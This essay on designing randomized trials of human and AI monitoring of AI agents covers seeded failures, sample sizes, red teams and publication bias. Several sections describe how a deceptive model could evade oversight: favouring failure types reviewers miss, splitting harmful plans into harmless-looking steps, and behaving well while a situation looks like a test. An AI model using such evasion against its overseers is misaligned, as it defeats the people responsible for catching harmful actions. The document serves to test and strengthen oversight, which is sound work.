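Before the trial starts, researchers can ask the people who will make the decision what they would do given each possible result. If every result would lead to the same decision, the trial is testing the wrong thing. *Principles and Guidelines for Randomized Controlled Trials in AI Evaluation* (2026) recommends stating the result, once the trial is over, in a single sentence that names the people and task, the kind of AI access, the outcome, the comparison group, the period, and the size and uncertainty of the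 effect. "AI makes clinics safer" does not meet this standard, because it names neither the tool nor the size of the effect.

### Ground truth that favours the tool

A trial that addresses the right question can still give biased results if its ground truth is wrong. Experts who establish the ground truth may look at the tool's output, perhaps to save time, and will then tend to find the failures it flagged and overlook those it missed. Some organizations go further and check only the flagged items.

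The catch rates from Bono's phishing trial show how much this can bias a result. Suppose the agent flags 80 of 100 malicious emails. Analysts with the agent catch 88% of the flagged emails and 54% of the others, while analysts without it catch 82% and 83%, respectively.

| How the researchers establish which emails were malicious | Detection rate with the agent | Detection rate without it | Apparent effect |
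|---|---|---|---|
| They find all 100 | 81.2% | 82.2% | −1.0 points |
| They find the 80 flagged emails and half of the other 20 | 84.2% | 82.1% | +2.1 points |
| They check only the 80 flagged emails | 88.0% | 82.0% | +6.0 points |

The analysts do the same work in all three rows. Leaving half of the agent's misses out of the record makes a small loss look like a gain, because the missing emails are the ones where assistance does harm. The agent's recorded detection rate also rises, from 80% to 89% in the second row and 100% in the third.

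To avoid this, the experts have to judge items without seeing the tool's output or which group an item came from, and they have to check at least a random sample of the items the tool passed. They also need evidence unaffected by the tool. At Penda, the physicians who counted errors worked from notes that the tool had prompted clinicians to lengthen, so hiding the group assignments was not enough.

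### Failures made too common

Researchers often add failures to a trial because real ones are too rare to give useful counts. This makes people look harder, or at least say "failure" more readily. *Managing Cognitive Bias in Human Labeling Operations for Rare-Event AI* (Epping, Caplin and colleagues, 2026) demonstrates this in laboratory experiments where students sorted images of white blood cells into cancerous and healthy ones, without AI help. Misses fell and false alarms rose as cancerous cells became more common. When 10% of the cells were cancerous, the students missed 51% of the cancerous ones, even though they knew the percentage.

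Epping and colleagues then ran a field experiment on a commercial platform where 290 people competed for small prizes by labelling medical images. A third of the images had known answers, which participants saw after responding. The researchers randomly set the share of cancerous cells among these images to 20% or 50%. The other images came without feedback, and 20% of them were cancerous in both conditions. On these, participants missed roughly 35% to 40% of the cancerous cells when 20% of the images with feedback were cancerous. When 50% were, participants missed fewer and raised more false alarms.

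The feedback may not be the only cause, because raising the share of cancerous cells to 50% in a third of the images also raised the overall share from 20% to 30%. Either way, people applied what they had learned from one set of images to another set whose failure rate had not changed. Seeded errors in a trial of oversight could have the same effect, especially if overseers find out afterwards which ones they missed.

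An artificially high failure rate probably makes overseers in both groups appear to perform better than they would in normal work, but its effect on the difference between the groups is harder to predict. The trial will understate the benefit of assistance if flags keep people alert when failures are rare, and overstate it if most flags are false when failures are rare and people learn to dismiss them. Researchers could measure this effect by randomly assigning failure rates as well as tools.

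The experts who establish the ground truth may also miss rare failures, for the same reason. Adding more judges does not necessarily help. When each person misses more than half of the failures, a majority vote tends to miss even more, as happened with the students at 10%. On the platform, the majority of nine people still missed 28% of cancerous cells when 20% of the images with feedback showed them. Epping and colleagues reduced this to about 9%, with about 3% false alarms, by asking people for probabilities and correcting these using images with known answers. An expert panel could use the same method if it had some cases with certain answers.

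### Overseers who know they are being watched

People who use AI in their own offices are probably less attentive than the participants in Dissanayake and colleagues' experiment. Before the experiment, the researchers interviewed 12 regular AI users. One described scrolling through YouTube while a coding agent worked, and another gave the agent an instruction, did something else and came back to look at the result. Participants in the experiment wore glasses that recorded what they looked at and a watch that measured their heart rate. They had nothing else to do, and most did some checking beyond what the rules required.

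Low stakes may bias results in the opposite direction. Some interviewees said they checked important work carefully and let unimportant work through, and a short exercise for a researcher is unimportant. An experiment can also change how much people use the tool. Some developers in METR's first trial said they had used AI more than they normally would because they were in a study, although their results were similar to the other developers'.

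Researchers could test for such differences by comparing participants' behaviour in the trial with their ordinary work logs. If reviewers spend four minutes on a code change during the trial and one minute in a normal week, their detection rate in the trial is probably higher than in their ordinary work.

### Who runs the trial and what gets published

Companies that sell or use the tools ran or took part in many of the trials used to argue for AI assistance, including those at Microsoft, Meta and Penda. These companies have the data, users and money to run trials, and Meta reported results that counted against its own tool. But a company can choose conditions that suit its product. Bono's headline figures, for example, are for a phishing agent that makes no errors.

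A trial's scenarios can favour a tool even when the statistics are correct. Becker and colleagues criticize an earlier experiment in which developers finished 56% faster with the coding assistant GitHub Copilot. The task was to write a very basic web server, which is unlike most programming and probably close to examples in the model's training data. An assistant for overseers would have the same advantage if its developer tested it on the kinds of failure it was trained to find. Someone other than the developer should therefore choose the failures.

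Companies can also control what outsiders publish. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), which is not a trial, states that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR had found most informative. Anthropic's reason was that the information could help its competitors. However, METR had the right to disclose that there were redactions and whether its findings depended on the redacted evidence.

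*Artificial Intelligence in the Firm* (Chen and Stratton, 2026), an observational study of coding tools at 718 firms, had a better arrangement. The company that supplied the data could review the manuscript for confidential information but not for its scientific content. Such a contract protects the conclusions, but it doesn't stop a partner from withholding unfavourable data at the start. One researcher interviewed by Paskov and colleagues noted that contracts can secure the right to publish, but those who depend on a developer for access may be unable to insist on one.

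Exclusions made after the fact are harder to judge. Epping and colleagues excluded everyone who labelled fewer than 200 images. That was the minimum for winning a prize, so the researchers probably did not choose it to improve their results. But participants reached or missed it after they had been assigned to a condition. If one version of the task was more tedious and its less committed participants gave up, those who remained would be more diligent than the participants in other conditions. Reporting the results with and without the excluded people would show whether the rule affected them. Two of the researchers also worked for Centaur Labs, whose platform the study used.

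Of the 16 studies discussed in the RAND interviews, nine had been published, four were under review, and three were not expected to appear because of security or commercial concerns. Readers can't infer from those concerns whether the missing studies found that AI helped. A company may prefer to publish trials in which its product helped overseers and trials in which its model failed to help an attacker.

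When only favourable results are published, the published effects are too large. Suppose an assistant truly adds 3 points to the detection rate, and many teams run trials with a standard error of 3 points. About one in six will get a significant gain at the usual threshold of p < 0.05. If only those trials are published, their average gain will be about 7.5 points. *Principles and Guidelines for Randomized Controlled Trials in AI Evaluation* cites evidence that repeat studies in the social and behavioural sciences typically find effects less than half as large as the originals, which is what this kind of selection would produce.

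The same guidelines recommend a stricter threshold, p < 0.005, for new claims about the effects of AI. This would reduce false discoveries, but if journals and companies still published only significant results, it would make the exaggeration worse. In the example, the average published gain would rise to about 9.6 points. The stricter threshold therefore works only if researchers also register their trials in advance and disclose all outcomes, as the guidelines require. A public register would also show which trials had started but never reported a result.

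## Designing a trial for rare or deceptive failures

Suppose a company has people review its AI agents' actions before the agents carry them out. It is considering a monitor, a second AI model that reads each proposed action and shows the reviewer a warning if something looks wrong. Reviewers now catch about 60% of the harmful actions, and the company would pay for the monitor if that rose to 75%. These invented figures are enough to plan a trial.

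### From 150 failures to 22 reviewers

The company randomly assigns half of its reviewers to see the warnings. By convention, it accepts a 5% chance of finding a difference where none exists and wants an 80% chance (the trial's "power") of detecting a real one. If p₁ and p₂ are the two detection rates, each group must judge about

n = (1.96 + 0.84)² × [p₁(1 − p₁) + p₂(1 − p₂)] ÷ (p₂ − p₁)²

failures, where 1.96 and 0.84 are the values from the normal curve that correspond to 5% and 80%. For 60% and 75%, n is about 150. Detecting a rise to only 65% would take nearly ten times as many.

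If one action in 1,000 is a failure, each group must review 150,000 actions to see 150 failures, which takes 1,250 hours at 30 seconds an action. If the researchers plant enough errors to make failures 5% of all actions, each group needs to review only 3,000 actions, which takes 25 hours.

This assumes that every judgment is independent, but some reviewers are better than others. Suppose each reviewer judges 20 failures, and the correlation between one reviewer's judgments is 0.1. The formula given earlier, 1 + (m − 1)ρ, then multiplies the required number of failures by 2.9, to 435 per group, which would take 22 reviewers. Each reviewer would need a little over three hours to review 400 actions.

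A correlation of 0.1 implies that reviewers' true detection rates vary with a standard deviation of about 15 points. Airport data suggest that a correlation this high may be too pessimistic. Many airports test their baggage screeners with threat image projection, which adds stored X-ray images of weapons to the X-rays of passengers' bags. In *Reliability and validity of threat image projection data*, Buser, Schwaninger and colleagues analysed 1.2 million such tests of 728 screeners at a European airport. Depending on the half-year, each screener needed between 93 and 189 tests before 70% of the variation in scores reflected real differences between screeners. That implies a correlation of only about 0.01 to 0.025.

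| Failures per reviewer | Reviewers per group if the correlation is 0.1 | Reviewers per group if it is 0.02 |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 29 | 18 |
| 20 | 22 | 11 |
| 40 | 19 | 7 |

Screeners share the same training and certification, so they probably differ less from one another than people who review agents do. Until a pilot provides a better figure, a correlation of 0.1 is the safer assumption. Giving each reviewer more failures would then only slightly reduce the number of reviewers needed. Testing everyone on 20 seeded failures before assignment, and adjusting for their scores, could at best cut the number of reviewers from 22 to 12, but each would review twice as much.

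False alarms need their own calculation. The 22 reviewers would judge 8,360 acceptable actions, but if each reviewer's judgments also have a correlation of 0.1, they carry only as much information as about 215 independent ones. With a false alarm rate of 5%, the estimated difference between the groups would be uncertain by plus or minus about 4 points, so the monitor could nearly double the rate without anyone being sure of it. A company that worries about false alarms therefore needs to add reviewers rather than give each reviewer more actions to judge.

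Each reviewer stays in one group throughout. If the company also wants to know how reviewers change over months, it could use the stepped double wedge design of Wang and Baiocchi, but it would need far more people.

### Planting failures that look real

Airports have planted fake threats in live screening for decades, and their experience shows what seeded errors can measure. At the airport Buser and colleagues studied, the system added images of weapons to the scans of 2.9% of bags. When a screener pressed the alarm button, the system immediately revealed whether the weapon was one of these images. If it was, the screener inspected the bag again with the image removed.

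The airport also sent people through security with real prohibited items in their baggage. Screeners who scored one standard deviation higher on the projected images had nearly 50% higher odds of catching these items. Overall, screeners caught 79% of the smuggled items, a lower share than they caught of the projected ones. Buser and colleagues conclude that the tests can be used to compare screeners or track changes over time, but that a score of 90% does not mean a screener would catch 90% of actual threats.

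A randomized trial mainly needs a fair comparison, so it still works if the seeds are somewhat too easy. But if they are much too easy, both groups will catch nearly all of them and the monitor can't help much. At the airport, average scores rose over four years and the differences between screeners shrank, either because people improved or because they had learned the images. Buser and colleagues recommend replacing the easiest images when the average approaches 90%. A trial can avoid familiarity by never showing a reviewer the same seed twice.

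Overseers may also learn to recognize signs that a threat was planted instead of learning to detect the threat itself. In *How Realistic Is Threat Image Projection for X-ray Baggage Screening?* (Riz à Porta, Sterchi and Schwaninger, 2022), 51 screeners rated 600 X-ray images with projected weapons. They judged that 34% had a visible flaw or showed an unrealistic scene, such as a gun lying on top of a small purse. The share was 65% for weapons projected onto loose items in a tray and 8% for weapons projected onto bags.

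The difference suggests that a seed needs a believable setting. A command to delete the customer database in the middle of a task about spelling mistakes is as out of place as the gun on the purse. A better way to make a seed would be to take the record of a real task, change one step and rewrite the later steps to match. Before the trial, the researchers could mix these seeds with real past failures and ask experienced reviewers to tell them apart. If the reviewers do much better than guessing, the seeds need more work.

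AI can do much of the drafting of seeded failures. *What Did the Agent Actually Do?* (2026) describes a set of test cases for people who oversee coding agents. In some, the agent silently omits a requirement, and in others it substitutes code that does something different. AI helped choose which requirements to omit and drafted the substitutions, with tests and explanations. People checked the results. In a trial of an AI monitor, if the same model writes the seeded failures and runs the monitor, the failures could be unusually easy or hard for the monitor to recognize.

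The system must never carry out a seeded action, even if the reviewer approves it. Reviewers should know that the trial includes tests, but not learn which actions were tests until it ends. Buser and colleagues warn that screeners who only see projected threats may assume a bag is safe once the system tells them that nothing was projected. A reviewer who has learned that every dangerous command is a test could make the same mistake.

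### Three types of error

The mix of seeded cases can determine a trial's result. In *AI at the Front Lines of Platform Governance* (Sekwenz, Biswas and colleagues, 2026), 450 people were asked to report illegal posts on a simulated social network and choose the provision of German criminal law that each post broke. One group worked without AI, another saw a single AI-suggested provision with a short explanation, and a third saw AI arguments for and against several provisions. For everyone with AI help, the AI favoured the wrong provision on one of the two illegal posts.

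The researchers used three types of error. A near miss was a plausible provision close to the right one, such as incitement to crime instead of hate speech. An overbreadth error was a related provision that was too broad, and an out-of-scope error was a legally irrelevant one. People were least likely to choose the right provision after a near miss. The odds of choosing it were 2.7 times as high after an overbreadth error and 10 times as high after an out-of-scope error.

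When the AI was wrong, 74% of those who saw arguments on both sides chose the right provision, compared with 46% of those who saw a single suggestion. When it was right, the figures were 82% and 87%, a difference that could be due to chance. The advantage of seeing both sides was much smaller for out-of-scope errors, which people rejected more easily. A trial that planted only such errors would have missed most of the difference between the two tools.

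Sekwenz and colleagues inserted errors into the AI's advice, but a trial could insert the same types of error into an agent's actions. For example, the agent's task could be to share a sales file with a colleague.

| Type of error | What the agent does |
|---|---|
| Near miss | Shares the file with another colleague who has the same surname |
| Overbreadth | Gives the right colleague access to the whole customer database |
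| Out of scope | Sends the file to an address outside the company |

The company should plant all three and report the detection rate for each. Unlike the researchers, it should keep participants who report harmless posts, because excluding them removes the false alarms from the data.

People also disagree about which actions are failures. In *Oversight Has a Capacity* (2026), reviewers who labelled the risk of 125 agent actions agreed only moderately (a kappa of 0.52, where 1 is perfect agreement), so the paper treats no single label as the ground truth. A trial could plant only errors that every member of an expert panel calls a failure, and score stops on disputed actions separately. The detection rate would then apply only to clear failures, and the rate for borderline ones would probably be lower.

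### When the model adapts to its overseers

The average over a set of seeds can be a poor guide to what happens when a model favours the failures that overseers miss. The invented example below adds a fourth type, a harmful plan that the agent splits into harmless-looking steps.

| Type of failure | Caught without the monitor | Caught with it |
|---|---|---|
| Out of scope | 70% | 95% |
| Overbreadth | 65% | 85% |
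| Near miss | 60% | 75% |
| Split into harmless-looking steps | 45% | 45% |
| Average | 60% | 75% |

With equal numbers of each type, the trial measures the 15-point gain the company hoped for. But a model that used only split plans would get past reviewers 55% of the time, with or without the monitor. A model could come to favor split plans without working this out, because training that penalizes the harmful actions overseers catch makes the ones they miss more likely to survive.

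Adding more planted failures in the same proportions would only make the same averages more precise. Reporting results separately for each type of failure helps, but only with the types that somebody thought to include.

The company could set up two red teams of people or models, one for each group of reviewers, to try to get harmful actions past them. Both groups would get the same seeds in the first round. After that, each red team would see what got past its own group and write the next round accordingly. The teams have to be separate because a deceptive model would adapt to whatever oversight it faced. If the company used attacks tuned to the monitor on both groups, the unassisted reviewers would face attacks designed to beat a different defence and would look better than they are.

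If the monitor's advantage fell from 15 points in the first round to 3 in the fourth, it would mostly help catch failures that nobody was trying to hide. That help would still be worth having, but the company would know not to rely on the monitor against deception.

A red team is still an imperfect substitute for the model it imitates. The team gets a few rounds, while a model in training may get millions of attempts, and the team may be less capable than the model. Even the airport's smugglers could not adapt freely, since they followed a protocol written by the airport's quality control team.

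### Two groups of reviewers and five ways to decide

The trial should compare at least the human alone, the AI alone and the human with AI. As at Penda, the monitor can run silently on the unassisted group's actions. This measures the AI alone and lets the company calculate how the two independent judgments would perform if combined afterwards. Suppose the reviewers catch 60% of failures and the monitor 80%, each has a false alarm rate of 5%, and their errors are unrelated.

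| Rule | Detection rate | False alarm rate |
|---|---|---|
| Reviewer alone | 60% | 5% |
| Monitor alone | 80% | 5% |
| Stop only if both object | 48% | 0.3% |
| A second reviewer settles disagreements | 74% | 0.7% |
| Stop if either objects | 92% | 9.8% |

If missing a failure would be very harmful, stopping an action whenever either reviewer objects may be best. Settling disagreements between reviewers catches almost as many failures as the company hopes to catch by showing warnings, with very few false alarms. In practice, reviewers make some of the same mistakes, so combining their judgments would work less well than the table suggests. The company can calculate how well each combination works from the trial's data if at least two unassisted reviewers judge each action.

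*Beyond AI advice* (Berger, Analytis and colleagues, 2026) compared the tie-breaking rule with the usual arrangement, in which a person sees the AI's advice and decides. It used ten existing datasets with about 41,000 human decisions, on tasks such as diagnosing skin cancer and spotting fake videos. Tie-breaking was more accurate in all ten datasets, by 4.45 points overall.

Tie-breaking worked because the second person did not have to change their mind. When the AI was right and a person's first judgment was wrong, the person switched to the AI's answer only 34% of the time, whereas an independent tie-breaker sided with the AI 71% of the time. But tie-breaking protected less well against the AI's errors. When the AI was wrong and the first person was right, tie-breakers rejected the AI's answer 47% of the time, compared with 80% for people who saw its advice. Overall, tie-breaking gained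 about 10 points where the AI was right and lost about 12 where it was wrong. At those rates, tie-breaking is better if the AI is right more than about 53% of the time. However, a deceptive agent would try to create cases where the AI monitor is wrong, and tie-breaking does worse in those cases.

The comparison also gives tie-breaking more human labour, since a second person had to decide in 22% to 49% of cases. With rare failures, a second person would be needed less often. In the example above, the reviewer and monitor would disagree on about 11% of actions.

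Berger and colleagues simulated this rule by pairing up people who had judged the same case separately, but nobody ran it as a trial. A real tie-breaker would know that a colleague and the AI had disagreed, and might look harder or try to guess which of them was right. If the rule looks best in the company's calculations, the company should test it on a third group of reviewers.

### What to count

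The main outcomes should be how many failures reviewers catch and how many false alarms they raise, rather than something easier to count, such as how many warnings they open. *Human oversight of agentic systems in practice* notes that most controlled studies of oversight rely on proxy measures. But Dissanayake and colleagues conclude from their experiment with coding agents that activity, confidence, and even the correctness of the final code are each not enough alone to show whether a person is really overseeing an agent.

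The company then has to adjust the results for the base rate of failures in its normal work. Suppose the monitor raises the detection rate by 15 points and the false alarm rate by 1 point.

| Per 1,000 actions | Extra failures caught | Extra wrongful stops |
|---|---|---|
| In the trial, with 5% failures | 7.5 | 9.5 |
| In normal work, with 0.1% failures | 0.15 | 10 |

In the trial, the monitor seems to lead to little more than one wrongful stop for each extra failure caught, but in normal work it leads to about 67. That number could be higher if reviewers become less alert when failures are rare.

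Time includes both the minutes reviewers spend and the delay before the agent can continue. A monitor that saves reviewers time may lengthen the delay.

Harm is harder to measure, because a detection rate counts a deleted test file and a deleted customer database equally. Before the trial starts, experts can rate the damage each seeded failure would do. Researchers can also replay the agent's run. *ReplayRCA* (2026) describes a test in which an AI supervisor watches an agent in a simulated office and can replace one irreversible action, after which the agent continues on its own. The supervisor loses credit both for letting the agent make a mistake and for breaking a run that would have succeeded.

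With human reviewers, the company could rerun each task in a safe copy of its systems, once with the action allowed and once with it stopped. The difference in damage is the harm averted, which can be negative. Agents behave differently from run to run, so each version needs several runs. Unlike a false alarm rate, replays also show whether a wrongful stop delayed the task by a minute or prevented the agent from completing it.

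### What to register and report

Before the trial starts, the company should publicly register the main outcome, the number of reviewers, and how it will analyse the data. It could adapt two checklists from medicine. SPIRIT-AI, set out in *Guidelines for clinical trial protocols for interventions involving artificial intelligence*, adds 15 items to the standard checklist for a trial's protocol. CONSORT-AI, set out in *Reporting guidelines for clinical trial reports for interventions involving artificial intelligence* (Liu, Cruz Rivera and colleagues, 2020), covers the finished report. Its 14 items include the version of the AI used, any changes to it during the trial, how its output contributed to decisions, and what errors it made.

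A third checklist, DECIDE-AI, covers small early studies in live work, before a large trial. *Reporting guideline for the early stage clinical evaluation of decision support systems* (Vasey, Nagendran and colleagues, 2022) lists 17 AI-specific items and 10 general ones, and emphasizes safety and how people use the system. The company's pilot would be such a study. Having a few reviewers work with the monitor for a week could show that they never notice the warnings, and would give a first estimate of how much reviewers differ.

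Researchers often don't follow these checklists fully. Ko, Hwang and colleagues (2026), in *Reporting Gaps and Challenges in Randomized Trials of Generative AI*, examined 74 reports of medical trials, nearly all of language models. Only 23% fully reported the AI's version, 34% how people interacted with it, and 36% its errors. A report counted only if it answered every question under an item. For the version, one question was whether earlier studies had used the same one, so many of the other reports probably did name the model.

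The checklists also have gaps. Ko and colleagues point out that CONSORT-AI does not cover the system prompt (the standing instructions a model receives) or the settings that control its answers, either of which can change a monitor's behaviour. Liu and colleagues deliberately left out systems that keep learning. A trial of oversight would have to report all this for both the monitor and the agent, along with who wrote the seeds, how common they were and how many there were of each type.

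Publishing the seeds themselves in advance would spoil them, since reviewers could read them and future models could train on them. The company could instead give them to an independent body before the trial, so that nobody can later replace the ones on which the monitor performed badly.

### Trials are slower than model releases

If a trial takes a year, the company will no longer be using the monitor or the agent it tested by the time the results arrive. Repeating the trial for each new model would not help, since the next model would arrive before the results. GovAI's *Five lessons from having helped run an AI-Biology RCT* describes this problem in an eight-week trial, run in the summer of 2025, of whether AI helped 153 novices with laboratory work. Four new frontier models came out during the trial. Companies usually have only days or weeks between finishing a model and releasing it.

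GovAI proposes running trials about twice a year, alongside the faster benchmarks that companies run on every model. The trials would show whether the benchmarks still predict what people can do. Trials this infrequent make sense only if the company can tighten its safeguards after a bad result. It can usually do so by restoring an old monitor or adding reviewers, though neither step undoes damage an agent has already done.

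The biology trial cost $1.9 million, which is within the range for building leading biology benchmarks. Four people worked on it for more than a year, and GovAI names skilled operations staff as the main bottleneck. Most costs were fixed, so adding another model would have been cheap.

A trial of oversight should be easier to repeat. In the example, the 44 reviewers would do about 150 hours of reviewing in total. Most of the work would go into writing the seeds, setting up the software and training staff, and much of that would carry over to the next trial. The company could also plant failures permanently at a low rate, as airports do. Each time it updated the monitor, it could give the new version to a random half of its reviewers and have a result within weeks. The objection is a good reason not to run a single large trial, but it applies much less to a permanent programme.

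### If AI reviewers are better than people

Once a monitor catches 99% of failures, studying how to help human reviewers seems to have little value. Reviewers may only slow the agent down or overrule correct warnings. Anthropic's testers, for example, refused only 6 dangerous commands that the classifier had missed.

Whether human reviewers still add anything depends on the share of the monitor's misses that they catch. If either the reviewers or the monitor can stop an action, reviewers who catch 60% of those misses raise the share of failures caught by 12 percentage points when the monitor alone catches 80%, but by only 0.6 points when it catches 99%.

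A trial would need an enormous sample to detect a 0.6-point difference directly, but it can measure b instead. The company could generate 15,000 candidate failures, run the monitor on them, and take the 150 or so it misses. It could then plant these in the work of reviewers who cannot see the monitor's verdicts. If the reviewers catch almost none of them, the objection is right about failures of that kind, and the company should stop paying people to look for them.

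Even a high b may not justify checking everything. Suppose the company's agents take 10 million actions a month, of which 10,000 are failures. The monitor misses 100 of these failures, and reviewers would catch 60 of those. Reviewing all 10 million actions at 30 seconds each would take about 83,000 hours, or nearly 1,400 hours for each extra failure caught. The objection is therefore probably correct for routine actions. For the few that could do severe and irreversible damage, 1,400 hours per extra failure caught might be reasonable, and reviewing only those actions would take far less time overall. A trial should measure b on these actions.

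### Deception that nobody can sample

The hardest objection is that a trial can only include failures somebody has already imagined. *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* (2026) argues that nobody can list all the ways an agent might fail, because developers build agents to work flexibly in new situations, and that most companies could not afford thorough testing. Deception makes this worse, because a future model might behave well for as long as its situation looks like a test, or hide harm in ways no red team has thought of. A good trial result could then do harm if it led the company to give its agents more freedom.

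A trial that plants failures for reviewers to find can only measure how well they catch failures like the planted ones, however large the sample. If reviewers caught all of 300 independent planted failures, the company could be 95% confident that they miss fewer than 1% of similar failures, but it would have learned nothing about how often they miss other kinds.

But the same is true of benchmarks, audits and experience in normal use, so the objection is no reason to prefer any of them to a trial. *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* concludes that people must supervise agents while they work. That makes it more important to know how well people do this, and a trial can at least show when they do it badly. If reviewers miss half of the failures that nobody tried very hard to hide, the company has good reason not to rely on them to catch a model that tries to hide its failures. Even if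 reviewers catch nearly all of the failures in the trial, the company still needs safeguards that work when nobody notices a problem, such as denying agents access to systems where a single action could be catastrophic.
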